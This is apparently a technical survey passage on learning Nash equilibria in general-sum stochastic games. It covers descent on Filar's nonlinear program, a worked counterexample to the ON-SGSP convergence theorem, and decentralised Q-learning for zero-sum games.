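A guess is feasible if it satisfies these constraints and its strategies are valid probabilities. Each bracket is then an average of gaps v^i(x) − Q^i(x,a^i), none of which is negative, so f can't be negative. If f is zero, every action played with positive probability has a gap of zero. Together with the constraints, this gives the two conditions on Bellman errors that characterise an equilibrium. A feasible guess is therefore a stationary Nash equilibrium, with the correct values, exactly when f is zero. An equilibrium always exists, so the minimum of f is zero, and a solver that stops at a higher value has failed.

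The survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares the problem to policy iteration. Minimising f resembles computing the values of a strategy, and the constraints resemble the step that looks for better actions.

We can't minimise each player's part of f separately, because Q^i depends on the other player's strategy. The gate game with the fee of 1/2 for shutting the gate shows what would go wrong. For each pair of strategies, the table uses the feasible values that make the total smallest:

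| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's part | Player 2's part | f/(1 − β) | Largest true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Open | 0.29 | 0 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Move | Open | 0 | 1.38 | 5.50 | 3.14 |
| Move | Shut | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Stay | Shut | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| Move with probability 0.36 | Shut with probability 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each of the first four rows, one player's part is zero because that player is using a best response. Minimising that part alone could stop there, even though the other player could still gain by switching.

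### What a small total guarantees

A computer will rarely reach a total of exactly zero. Filar and colleagues prove that at a feasible point with total γ, no player can gain more than γ/(1 − β) by changing strategy. The proof resembles the one for the earlier bound on Bellman errors. The constraints ensure that no strategy of player i earns more than v^i(x) against the other player's current strategy. No single bracket can be larger than the total, so the current strategies fall short of v^i(x) by at most γ per stage.

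The last two columns of the table compare this bound with the true gain. The bound is exact in three of the four pure pairs, where all of the total comes from state 1 and the process never leaves that state. In games with many states, the bound can be far larger than the true gain, because the proof uses only the largest bracket, while γ is the sum of all of them.

Discounting matters here too. Filar and colleagues also give a program for long-run average reward, but in that case a small total doesn't guarantee that the strategies are close to an equilibrium.

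### The experiment

Prasad and Bhatnagar put two robots on a 4 by 4 grid with objects in two of the corners. At each stage, each robot picks a target, which can be its own cell or any neighbouring one, including diagonally. It may miss the target and land on another nearby cell, with the probability halving for each extra step of distance from the target. A robot earns 1 for reaching an object, and both robots lose 1/2 if they land on the same cell. The game uses β = 0.75 and ends when the robots have collected both objects.

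The board has sixteen cells, and a state consists of the two robots' positions and a record of which objects are left. There are 647 states, including one for the end of the game, and each robot has a value in each state, which gives 1,294 values to find. Each robot also has 4,169 action probabilities, so the problem has 9,632 variables. Each action of each robot adds one constraint on its marginal value and one on its probability, for a total of 16,676 constraints.

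The search started with both robots choosing uniformly at random. With the strategies fixed, the constraints are linear in the values, so linear programming can find a feasible starting point. The total at that point was about 102.37, or only about 0.08 per robot and state. But the resulting limit on a robot's possible gain is 409, which is useless because a robot's earnings over the whole game always lie between −2 and 2.

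From there, Prasad and Bhatnagar used a modified version of Herskovits's 1986 method. Each iteration searches for a direction that lowers the total and leads away from any nearby constraint boundary. Finding this direction requires solving linear equations with a 16,676 by 16,676 matrix, which is manageable because only about 4% of its entries are nonzero. Along a straight line the total is a cubic function of the distance travelled, so the algorithm can calculate the best step length directly.

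The algorithm converged after 278 iterations, with a total reported only as close to zero. To guarantee that neither robot could gain more than 0.01, the total would have to be at most 0.0025.

Each robot chooses one action with certainty unless the other is close by, in which case both randomise. This makes sense because robots that are far apart can't collide at the next stage, so each can head for an object. When they are close, each tries to avoid the cell the other is about to enter without seeing the other's choice. The strategies also settled sooner in cells near the objects than in cells farther away.

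The method doesn't scale well. A 10 by 10 grid with two objects in the corners would have 29,207 states and about 922,000 constraints. Prasad and Bhatnagar estimate that the work per iteration grows with the cube of the number of actions, so each iteration would take about 170,000 times as much work, although the many zeros in the matrix reduce this. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* puts the limit for this and related methods at tens of states. The robot experiment shows that this limit is somewhat too low, but not by enough to matter for most applications.

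### Why it is hard to go downhill

Each player's expected future value is a product of three unknowns (player 1's probabilities, player 2's probabilities and the values), so f is cubic. No unknown is multiplied by itself, so f curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Prasad and colleagues rule out Newton's method for this reason.

The feasible region isn't convex either, so a straight line between two feasible points can leave it. In the gate game, player 1's constraints allow values of 6 in state 1 and 8 in state 2 when the gate is always open, and 4 and 12 when it is always shut. Halfway between these points, the gate is shut half the time and the values are 5 and 10. Moving is then worth ¾ (½ × 5 + ½ × 10) = 5.625, which is more than state 1's value of 5, so the midpoint is not feasible.

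We might try alternating between values and strategies, since each is easier to find when the other is fixed. Prasad and Bhatnagar report that this failed in their simulations. The gate game with the fee shows how it can happen. If we start from "always stay, always open", the best feasible values for player 1 are 36/7 and 48/7, and those for player 2 are −4 and −6. This gives a total of 2/7. With these values fixed, if player 1 moves with probability m and player 2 shuts the gate with probability q, the total is

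f = 2/7 + (3/14) m (1 − q) + q/2

This is smallest when m and q are both zero, which is where we started, so the procedure is stuck after one round.

The total can be reduced from this point only by changing values and strategies together. If player 2 starts to shut the gate, moving is worth less to player 1, so player 1's values can fall too. When q reaches 1/3, the total has dropped from 0.29 to 0.17. Raising m to 0.36 then brings it to zero, at the equilibrium.

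Steepest descent changes values and strategies together in the direction that lowers f fastest. Since f is an average of the gaps between the values and the constraint boundaries, lowering it tends to close those gaps. Prasad and Bhatnagar found that the steepest direction usually pointed straight at a boundary, where the search got stuck. They chose Herskovits's method because it stays strictly inside the feasible region.

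### A minimum in the wrong place

Even inside the region, f can have local minima above zero. At such a point, every small feasible change increases the total, but the strategies are not an equilibrium. Prasad and Bhatnagar warn about this without giving an example, but a game with one state and two actions is enough to show it.

Suppose that action B always earns 4, whatever the other player does. Action A earns 3 if the other player also chooses A and 0 if the other player chooses B. Neither player has a reason to choose A, so both choosing B is the only equilibrium, and it's also the best outcome for both.

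Suppose β = 3/4 and both players always choose A. The smallest feasible value for each player is 16, because a player could switch to B and earn 4 at every stage. Each player's part of f is 16 − (3 + ¾ × 16) = 1, so the total is 2. If player 1 starts choosing B with a small probability s, player 1's part falls to 1 − s. But player 2, who still chooses A, now earns less and would gain more by switching, so player 2's part rises to 1 + 3s. The total rises to 2 + 2s.

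It also goes up at first if both players change together:

| Probability of B for each player | Total f |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.63 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 0 |

If the players choose B with probabilities s and t, the smallest feasible total is 2 + 2s + 2t − 6st. When s and t are small, 6st is much smaller than 2s + 2t, so any small change away from A increases the total. A descent method that starts close enough to s = t = 0 will settle there, even though each player could gain 4 by switching to B while the other stays with A.

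The starting point therefore matters. When both players choose B with the same probability, the total falls towards the equilibrium only if that probability is above 1/3. A uniform start, like the one in the robot experiment, would work because it gives B a probability of 1/2. But if we replaced A with three identical copies, a uniform start would give B a probability of only 1/4, and descent would lead to the wrong minimum. So we can infer little from the success with the robots about other games, or even about other starting points in the same game.

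This problem doesn't arise in zero-sum games. With one state, the two players' rewards cancel in f, which removes the products and leaves a linear program. For zero-sum games with many states, Prasad and colleagues cite a theorem from Filar and Vrieze's textbook that every local minimum of their program is also a global one.

Researchers have measured how bad the wrong stopping points can be in general-sum games with one state. They usually scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and minimise the larger of the two players' possible gains instead of the sum. *On Tightness of Tsaknakis-Spirakis Descent Methods for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2021) shows that a player may still be able to gain up to 1/2 at a point where descent stops. A much simpler algorithm already guarantees that neither player can gain more than 1/2. Our example would come close to this limit if A earned just over 2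 against itself instead of 3. Both players choosing A would still be a local minimum, and each would be giving up almost half of the maximum payoff at every stage.

Methods in that literature address this by constructing a better pair of strategies from the stopping point. With this extra step, the method of Tsaknakis and Spirakis guarantees that neither player can gain more than 0.3393 of the payoff range by changing strategy alone, and *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2026) lowers that bound to below 1/3. Both results are for games with a single state, and a possible gain of a third of the payoff range is still far from equilibrium.

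For stochastic games, Prasad and colleagues later designed a descent direction meant to avoid bad local minima. Instead of using descent, other researchers follow a path of solutions that starts from separate one-player problems.

### Which stationary points are equilibria?

Herskovits's method is guaranteed to converge to a stationary point if the gradients of the constraints that hold with equality are linearly independent. At a stationary point, no small feasible change lowers f to first order. Prasad and Bhatnagar looked for a condition that determines when such a point is an equilibrium.

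They prove that a stationary point is an equilibrium if and only if, for every action, either its probability or its Bellman error is zero. In the example above, A has probability 1 and a Bellman error of −1, so the condition fails. The theorem is correct, but its condition is just another way of requiring f to be zero, which one can check directly at a stationary point.

Their second condition is a matrix test that doesn't involve the total. Together with the assumption about the slopes, it amounts to requiring that the slopes of all the constraints, including those that don't hold with equality, are linearly independent. If every stationary point of a game passed this test, descent would always find an equilibrium. Prasad and Bhatnagar call this a weak result because the test depends on the rewards, transition probabilities, values and strategies in ways that are hard to separate.

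No stationary point can pass this test, because there can't be more linearly independent slopes than unknowns. A player with k actions in a state has k unknowns there, one value and k − 1 free probabilities (the last probability follows from the others), but 2k constraints. The robot game has 8,338 free unknowns and 16,676 constraints. Even the equilibrium the robots reached would fail the test. So the second condition is not useful, and the first is useful only as a check after the search has finished.

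Each player can instead follow the slope of their own expected reward. In the example, both players then move straight to B, because neither takes account of the effect on the other's part of f. As in the existence proof by Barakat and colleagues, the resting points of this process are exactly the Nash equilibria if the players visit every state. But *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) notes that it's hard to show that the process ever comes to rest, whereas descent on f does, though possibly in the wrong place.

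### Uses that don't require solving it

The program is also useful without minimising f. In *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) start from recordings of experts and look for rewards that would explain their behaviour as an equilibrium. Any strategies make f zero when combined with their own values, so f can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. They therefore drop f and work with the constraints, which compare the experts' actions with the alternatives. They use the resulting theory to design an algorithm that trains several agents to imitate the experts, including in cooperative robot control tasks.

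*Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (Kalogiannis and Panageas, 2023) uses a program of this kind in a proof. In the games it studies, many players interact in pairs, the rewards add up to zero, and in each state a single player controls the transition to the next state. The proof starts with a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker version of correlated equilibrium in which no player gains by deciding beforehand to ignore the referee. If each player then randomises independently, choosing each action as often as the referee would have recommended it, the result is a Nash equilibrium. Efficient algorithms exist for approximate coarse correlated equilibria, so approximate Nash equilibria in these games can also be found efficiently. The argument fails if two or more players control the transitions in the same state.

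## A learning algorithm built on the value of each action

A descent method for the total f can get stuck at a point that isn't an equilibrium. In *Two-Timescale Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2015) proposed an update rule for the strategies, meant to avoid such points. They describe one version, ON-SGSP, as the first algorithm that learns a stationary Nash equilibrium from play in any finite discounted general-sum game. They require only that the process keeps returning to every state, whatever the players do.

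This theorem is false. Its proof has a gap, and a game as simple as the prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample. If the theorem were true, it would solve the problem that makes value iteration fail.

### One small problem for each state and player

The total f contains one bracket for each state and player. Prasad and colleagues turn each bracket into a minimisation problem of its own:

minimise Σ π^i(a^i|x) [ v^i(x) − Q^i(x,a^i) ]

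The sum runs over player i's actions in state x. Under the same constraints as before, it is zero only if every term is zero:

π^i(a^i|x) × [ Q^i(x,a^i) − v^i(x) ] = 0 for every action

Requiring this for both players in every state, together with the constraints, gives the earlier equilibrium condition on Bellman errors. Prasad and colleagues call it the stochastic game sub-problem (SG-SP) condition. Unlike the matrix test in Prasad and Bhatnagar's earlier work, it doesn't require the gradients of the constraints to be linearly independent.

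The two-robot game has 1,294 of these sub-problems. We can't solve them one at a time, for the same reason we couldn't minimise each player's part of f separately. But for any guess, the condition gives an error for each action. A player should use an action more often if its error is positive and less often if it is negative.

### Fast values and slow strategies

The offline version, OFF-SGSP, requires the rewards and transition probabilities. It makes two changes in every round. The value of each state moves towards what the current strategies earn:

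new v^i(x) = v^i(x) + c Σ π^i(a^i|x) × error^i(x,a^i)

The probability of each action also rises or falls:

new π^i(a^i|x) = π^i(a^i|x) ± b √π^i(a^i|x) × |error^i(x,a^i)|

If the results aren't valid probabilities, the algorithm replaces them with the nearest valid ones. Machine-learning researchers call such a method "actor-critic". The critic estimates values, and the actor changes the strategy.

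Both step sizes, b and c, shrink over time, but b has to shrink faster, so that b/c goes to zero. The strategies then change so slowly that the values have almost settled before each change.

The size of a strategy change depends on the player's own error, but its direction depends on both players' errors. The probability of a^i rises if this sum is positive and falls if it is negative:

summed error = E [ r^1 + β v^1(y) − v^1(x) ] + E [ r^2 + β v^2(y) − v^2(x) ]

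Here player i takes a^i, and the expectation is over the other player's action and the next state y. If i is player 1, the first term is player 1's Bellman error. The second term is the action's effect on player 2, compared with player 2's current value.

Prasad and colleagues use this sum because it gives the slope of f. If the values stay fixed and the probability of a^i rises slightly, f changes by minus the summed error times the rise. Following the sign of the sum therefore always lowers f. Prasad and colleagues argue that this direction, though not the steepest, leads only to equilibria.

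Because of the square root, an action with probability zero stays at zero. Every pair of pure strategies is therefore a resting point of the algorithm, because the actions in use have zero error and the others have zero probability. The proof has to show that the process moves away from the pure pairs that aren't equilibria. In their experiments, Prasad and colleagues also occasionally added a small amount to every probability and rescaled, to push the players off such points.

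ON-SGSP does the same without knowing the rewards or transition probabilities. After each stage, it computes a sample of each player j's error from the reward and the next state:

sampled error^j = r^j + β v^j(y) − v^j(x)

Each player uses these samples to update both players' values. For each of their own actions, each player also keeps a running average of the sum of the two players' samples. The sign of this average determines whether the probability of the action the player just took rises or falls, and the size of the change depends on the player's own latest sample.

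The players have to see each other's rewards, but not each other's strategies. Prasad and colleagues defend this requirement with a theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell that rules out convergence to equilibrium in general if players ignore each other's rewards.

ON-SGSP needs very little computation per round. For a game with 810,000 states, five actions per player and 25 possible next states, the formulas Prasad and colleagues give work out to about 1.1 billion multiplications per round for OFF-SGSP. ON-SGSP needs 11 per player, because it updates only the state the game is in. However, it may need many more rounds, and Prasad and colleagues have no result on how many.

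### The experiments

The first test is a game with one state and three actions per player, which Prasad and colleagues took from Hart and Mas-Colell. Each cell gives player 1's reward and then player 2's:

| | Player 2: first | Player 2: second | Player 2: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: first | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1: second | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1: third | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

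It has a pure equilibrium in which both players always choose the third action and earn 1 per stage. In a mixed equilibrium, both choose the first two actions half the time each and earn 1/2. Prasad and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times for 10,000 stages, with a discount factor of 0.8:

| Outcome | Nash-Q | Friend-Q | ON-SGSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No convergence, or convergence to something other than an equilibrium | 95 | 40 | 0 |
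| Mixed equilibrium | 2 | 0 | 99 |
| Pure equilibrium | 3 | 60 | 1 |

The paper's text doesn't match this table. The text says that friend-Q, the version of friend-or-foe learning in which players expect a friend, ended at a non-equilibrium in most runs, but the table shows that it reached the pure equilibrium in 60 runs. Friend-Q was less reliable than ON-SGSP, but when it succeeded, both players earned twice as much as in 99 of the 100 ON-SGSP runs.

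The second test is a "stick-together" game in which two players on a 30 by 30 grid try to meet. At each stage, each player chooses to stay or step to a neighbouring cell, but may land on a cell they didn't choose. The state consists of both positions, which gives 900 × 900 = 810,000 states. If the players are d steps apart, each receives 1 − e^d. This is 0 when they share a cell, −1.7 when they are one step apart, and about −10^25 when they are in opposite corners.

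| Algorithm | Where the players ended up | Rounds needed | Time for 50 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ON-SGSP | Within a 4 by 4 area | About 20 million | About 42 minutes |
| Nash-Q | Within an 8 by 8 area, strategies still changing | About 50 million | Nearly 50 hours |
| Friend-Q | Within an 8 by 8 area in a corner | About 30,000 | About 33 minutes |

Nash-Q is slow because it has to solve a one-shot game in every round. Friend-Q was by far the quickest to bring the players together, though not as closely. Prasad and colleagues point out that Friend-Q hardly explored the rest of the grid, so its strategy there is not an equilibrium.

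ON-SGSP also explored little. Twenty million rounds come to about 25 per state (Prasad and colleagues write 21). Away from the edges, the players have 25 possible pairs of actions, so on average they tried each pair about once per state. Prasad and colleagues also tried a simpler version in which strategies depend only on the horizontal and vertical distances between the players. This version has 900 cases instead of 810,000 states, and ON-SGSP settled within 200,000 rounds, or about five seconds.

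These results show that ON-SGSP can handle a large game. They don't show that it finds equilibria in games where the players' interests conflict, because both players in the stick-together game always receive the same reward. Prasad and colleagues also measured only how close the players came to each other, not how much either could gain by changing strategy.

### A test with the prisoner's dilemma

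The following calculation, which is not from the literature, applies the strategy update to the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other receives 0. The game has only one state, so the process always returns to it and the theorem applies. The only stationary equilibrium is mutual defection.

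Let p1 and p2 be the probabilities with which the players cooperate, and suppose that the values have settled, as the theorem assumes. Player 1 expects 3p2 at the next stage from cooperating and 1 + 4p2 from defecting. The Bellman error of cooperating is the difference between 3p2 and player 1's current average reward:

player 1's own error = 3p2 − [ p1 × 3p2 + (1 − p1)(1 + 4p2) ] = −(1 − p1)(1 + p2)

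This is negative for any p1 below 1, so player 1 should cooperate less. But if player 1 cooperates, player 2 expects 5 − 2p2, against 1 − p2 if player 1 defects. The effect on player 2 is therefore

player 2's error = (1 − p1) [ (5 − 2p2) − (1 − p2) ] = (1 − p1)(4 − p2)

and the two add up to

summed error = (1 − p1)(3 − 2p2)

This is positive for any p1 below 1, so the algorithm makes player 1 cooperate more. The same holds for player 2. If both players cooperate with the same probability, the errors when player 1 cooperates are:

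| Probability of cooperating | Player 1's own error | Player 2's error | Summed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.99 | 3.51 | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | −0.19 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a constant step size of 0.1, players who start with a 1/2 probability of cooperating cooperate more than 90% of the time after 11 updates. From any start where both sometimes cooperate, their probabilities of cooperating rise towards 1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. At β = 3/4, it is worth 12 to each player, but a player who always defected against an opponent who always cooperates would earn 20.

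Nothing protects a player who uses the algorithm, even though its result is arguably better than the equilibrium, which is worth only 4 to each player. Suppose player 2 always defects. The summed error for player 1's cooperation is then 3(1 − p1), which is still positive, so player 1 learns to always cooperate and earns nothing, when defecting would earn 1 per stage. This also contradicts the claim by Prasad and colleagues that ON-SGSP learns to play optimally against an opponent with a stationary strategy.

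### The step that fails

The gap is in Lemma 5 of the longer article (Lemma 11 in the conference version). The lemma is supposed to show that the process moves away from any resting point that isn't an equilibrium. At such a point, some unused action has a positive Bellman error for the player who could take it. In the proof, this is taken to imply that the slope of f for this action is negative, which would make the action's probability rise as soon as the player used it.

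That inference requires the sum of both players' errors to be positive, not just one player's error. At mutual cooperation, defecting has an error of +2 for the player who defects and −3 for the other. The sum is −1, so the algorithm suppresses defection. In this game, the process does the opposite of what the lemma claims. It moves toward mutual cooperation and away from mutual defection, the only equilibrium. Pushing the players off their resting points makes this worse, because a small push away from mutual defection is enough to start the rise in cooperation.

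The summed error is the Bellman error that an action would have for a single planner who collects both players' rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two players together earn 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does, and 2 if neither does. A player who switches to cooperation raises this total by 3 if the other defects and by 1 if the other cooperates. If player 2 cooperates with probability p2, player 1's switch therefore raises the expected total by 3(1 − p2) + p2 = 3 − 2p2.

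How much harm this does depends on how the players' interests are related:

- If they always receive the same reward and have the same values, their errors are equal. The sum then has the right sign, so the stick-together game couldn't reveal the problem.
- In a zero-sum game, the errors cancel once the values have settled. The sum is zero for every action, and the strategies never change, whatever they are. Prasad and colleagues assume that a sign of zero causes no false resting points, but here every pair of strategies is one.
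- In the keep-or-send game, the total is highest if player 1 always sends and player 2 always keeps. The update leads there from almost every starting point, although player 2 would then gain by sending.

The theorem doesn't cover the keep-or-send game, because the players can stay in one state forever. Adding a small chance of landing in the other state would make the theorem apply without changing where the update leads.

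Why would a method that lowers f end up maximising the players' total reward? In a game with one state, f is

f = (1 − β)(v^1 + v^2) − expected (r^1 + r^2)

With the values held fixed, the only way to lower f is to raise the combined reward. The values then adjust and f returns to zero, as it does for any pair of strategies once the values have settled. Prasad and colleagues argue that the players have reached a solution if f isn't positive, but this is true only if no Bellman error is positive, which the algorithm never enforces. For the same reason, tracking f, as they did for OFF-SGSP in a stick-together game on a 3 by 3 grid, can't show that the strategies are close to an equilibrium.

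If the algorithm took the sign from the player's own error, both players would correctly learn to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. But in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, the strategies would circle the equilibrium forever. Even a correct version of Lemma 5 would only rule out stopping at the wrong point, without showing that the process stops.

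Another problem with ON-SGSP is that it uses the absolute value of a noisy sample. In the mixed equilibrium of the three-action game, a player earns 0 or 1 at each stage, so the sampled error is always −1/2 or +1/2. The expected error is zero, but the average absolute sample is 1/2. The proof treats the difference between these two values as noise and shows only that its variance is finite. Noise cancels out over time only if its average is zero, but here the average is 1/2.

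### Why the experiments came out differently

The three-action game is not one of shared rewards, yet ON-SGSP reached an equilibrium in all 100 runs. The proof can't explain this. The players' combined reward is 2 if both choose the third action and 1 otherwise. If they choose it with probabilities p3 and q3, its summed error for player 1 is

q3(1 − p3)

which is never negative. According to the analysis, the probability of the third action should never fall, but in 99 of the runs it fell to zero.

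The step sizes may be the reason. The theorem requires the values to change faster than the strategies, so b/c must go to zero. In the experiments, b was 0.2 and c was 0.1 for the first 1,000 rounds. After that, in round n, b was 1/n^0.75 and c was 1/n. The ratio b/c therefore grows, reaching 10 after 10,000 rounds and about 67 after 20 million. Prasad and colleagues write that c belongs to the slower timescale, which is the opposite of what their theorem assumes.

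When the values update slowly, the algorithm may behave differently. If the values start too low, the errors of all actions are positive for both players at first. The summed error is then positive for every action, and the size of each rise depends on the player's own reward, so actions with higher rewards for that player gain probability faster, as they should in a search for an equilibrium. With c at 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.8, the values in a one-state game take about 50 rounds to cover most of the distance to their correct level, and the strategies can change a great deal in that time.

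This is only a possible explanation. The prisoner's dilemma refutes the theorem, which is about values that have stopped changing, but it doesn't show what the program would do with the step sizes used in the experiments.

### How later work treats the claim

There seems to be no published criticism or correction of the proof, and later papers repeat the result. Chen and Li (2022), in *Decentralized Policy Gradient for Nash Equilibria Learning of General-sum Stochastic Games*, write that Prasad and colleagues established convergence to a Nash equilibrium.

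*A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Games* (2020) reuses the method for a game between a defender who inspects suspicious data flows in a computer and an attacker who tries to remain hidden. Rewards are long-run averages instead of discounted sums. The strategy update is almost the same, and the proof again uses one player's error to infer the sign of the summed error. The two players also have to share their errors during training, which a real attacker and defender would be unlikely to do, so training has to happen in simulation.

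*Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gave a counterexample to a lemma in Hu and Wellman's original 1998 convergence proof for their version of Q-learning, and stated stronger assumptions under which the lemma holds.

Other researchers have used measures that can't be zero at the wrong strategies. Pérolat, Strub and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium for General-Sum Markov Games from Batch Data*, add up two errors. The first is the gap between a player's guessed values and what the current strategies would give after one more stage. The second is the gap between those values and what the player's best action would give. At mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the first is zero, but the second is 2, the gain from defecting for one stage.

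Pérolat and colleagues prove that if all these gaps are small, the strategies are close to an equilibrium, at least on average over players and states. They then train a neural network to reduce the gaps, using a fixed record of past play. In their experiments on randomly generated games in which players take turns, the network learned approximate equilibria. But because the minimisation problem isn't convex, they can't guarantee that training will bring the gaps close to zero.

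*Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) keeps the total f but changes the values that go into it. For each pair of strategies, it uses what each player could earn with a best response, and not what the player currently earns. No Bellman error can then be positive, and the total is zero only at an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, without the uncertainty about transition probabilities that the paper also allows for, the total is

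p1(1 + p2) + p2(1 + p1)

The objective is 4 at mutual cooperation and 0 at mutual defection, and it falls whenever either player cooperates less. Descent therefore leads to mutual defection, the equilibrium of this game.

It doesn't always do so. In the earlier game where action B always earns 4, the total measured in this way has a local minimum where both players choose A, even though each could gain by switching to B. The convergence theorem in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* therefore guarantees convergence only to a stationary point of a smoothed version of the total, which need not be an equilibrium.

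Stronger guarantees exist for players who start close to an equilibrium. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (2022) proves that certain learning methods then reach the equilibrium exactly in a finite number of rounds, if every deviation from it would lower the deviating player's payoff. The number of rounds grows with the initial distance from the equilibrium and with the number of states and actions, and it is larger when deviations lower the payoff by less. An equilibrium in mixed strategies never meets this condition, because players who randomise are indifferent between the actions they use. The result therefore doesn't apply to the gate game with the fee or to the keep-or-send game, which have no pure equilibria.

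## Players who learn only from their own rewards

ON-SGSP requires players to see each other's rewards, which rivals rarely reveal. A shop, for example, knows its own earnings but not a competitor's. In zero-sum games and potential games, players can reach an equilibrium without this information, and even without knowing that another player exists. But no smooth, memoryless rule that ignores the other player's rewards reaches equilibrium in every general-sum game.

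### Estimating a marginal value by averaging

To estimate a joint-action value, a player has to see what the other player did. A marginal value is already an average over the other player's actions, so a player can estimate it by averaging their own results. If player i takes a^i in state x, earns r^i and arrives in state y, the sample

r^i + β v^i(y)

has the expected value Q^i(x,a^i), as long as v^i is correct. In the gate game, suppose player 2 shuts the gate half the time and player 1's values are 4 in state 1 and 6 in state 2. Each attempt to move gives a sample of 4.5 if it succeeds and 3 if it fails. The average is 3.75, which we calculated earlier from player 2's strategy. Player 1 doesn't need to know that there is a gate.

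Player 1's averages can mislead it when player 2 is learning too. Suppose player 2 shuts the gate half the time during player 1's first 100 attempts and then leaves it open. Moving is now worth at least 4.5, more than the 4 from staying, but player 1's average for moving is still about 3.75. It would take another 50 successful attempts to raise the average to 4, and player 1 has no reason to make them while it thinks staying is better. The state values in the samples also go out of date, because they depend on how both players will act later. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites examples from the 1990s in which independent learners failed to converge even though they shared the same reward.

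### Decentralised Q-learning

Sayin and colleagues designed an algorithm for zero-sum games in which each player observes only the state and their own reward. For every state x, player i keeps an estimate Q^i(x,a^i) for each of their own actions, an estimate v^i(x) of the state's value, and a count of visits.

Player i picks an action using a smoothed best response:

π^i(a^i|x) = exp( Q^i(x,a^i)/τ ) / Σ exp( Q^i(x,b)/τ )

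where the sum runs over all of player i's actions b, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. If staying is worth 4 and moving 3.75, player 1 stays with probability 0.73 at a temperature of 0.25 and 0.993 at 0.05. Smoothing keeps every action in use, so no estimate goes stale, and it removes the sudden jumps of an exact best response.

The player then updates the value of the action they took:

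new Q^i(x,a^i) = Q^i(x,a^i) + [ α/π^i(a^i|x) ] × [ r^i + β v^i(y) − Q^i(x,a^i) ]

Here α is a step size, and the algorithm caps the fraction α/π^i at 1. Dividing by the probability makes up for how rarely a player takes some actions. An action with probability 1/10 gets steps ten times as large, so on average all the estimates move at the same speed. With α = 0.1 and a probability of 0.27 for moving, a successful attempt raises the estimate from 3.75 to 4.03, and a failure lowers it to 3.47.

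The value of the state moves towards what the player's current mix earns:

new v^i(x) = v^i(x) + η [ Σ π^i(a^i|x) Q^i(x,a^i) − v^i(x) ]

Both step sizes shrink as the number of visits to the state grows, but η shrinks faster than α. In their simulations, Sayin and colleagues set α to 1/n^0.9 and η to 1/n at the nth visit.

### Why the state values have to be slow

If the state values hardly change while the action values settle, the players in each state face a one-shot game with almost fixed payoffs. Smoothed best responses converge in zero-sum one-shot games. The state value then moves a small step towards the value of that game. This is a slow version of Shapley's value iteration, which is a contraction. ON-SGSP instead updates values quickly and strategies slowly.

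Each player has their own estimates of the state values, so the one-shot games aren't zero-sum at first unless the initial estimates are exact opposites. *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) deals with the same problem. Both proofs construct a measure of progress that also works when the payoffs don't sum to zero, and use it to show that the players' estimates sum to zero in the limit.

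The two speeds take a long time to separate. With the step sizes used in the simulations, η is still a quarter of α after a million visits to a state.

### What the theorem guarantees

Sayin and colleagues prove convergence with probability 1 if both players use the algorithm. In one version of the theorem, some sequence of actions must lead from every state to every other, and the temperature falls to a floor ε above zero. The error in the values is then at most

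ε × log(number of action pairs) × g

using the state with the most action pairs. The factor g depends on the discount factor and is always larger than (3 − β)/(1 − β)². The zero-sum gate game meets the condition on the states. With β = 3/4, the bound is at best about 50 times the final temperature, so a floor of 0.01 allows an error of 0.5 in a value of 4. The actual error may be much smaller.

If the temperature falls to zero, the values converge exactly, but this requires every state to be reachable whatever the players do. The gate game doesn't meet this condition because player 1 can stay in state 1 forever. The temperature must also fall very slowly, so that players still try actions that look bad. With the formula and settings from the simulations, it would fall from 0.07 to only 0.066 after a million visits to a state.

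The theorem also establishes that each player's strategy, averaged over time, approaches equilibrium. If the opponent's strategy converges and the opponent keeps using every action, the learner's average strategy approaches a best response to it. The learner can therefore exploit a weak opponent, which minimax-Q doesn't do.

Sayin and colleagues give no rate of convergence. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the first bound on how much play such a method needs before the current strategies, not just their averages, are close to equilibrium.

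### The keep-or-send game again

The theorem doesn't cover general-sum games, but we can work out what the algorithm would do in the keep-or-send game, where value iteration cycles. This calculation is not from the literature. It assumes that the action values have settled and that both states' values move at the same average speed.

Let A be player 1's advantage from being in state 2 and B player 2's advantage from being in state 1. If player 1 sends with probability m and player 2 with probability q, the advantages change at the rates

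change in A = 3(1 − q) − (1 − m) + ¾(1 − m − q)A − A

change in B = 3m − (1 − q) + ¾(1 − m − q)B − B

where m and q are the smoothed best responses to A and B. These equations have a single resting point. They also shrink the area of any patch of starting points, which rules out cycles, so the values settle from any start. The probabilities of sending approach:

| Temperature | Player 1 | Player 2 |
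|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.638 | 0.397 |
| 0.01 | 0.664 | 0.414 |
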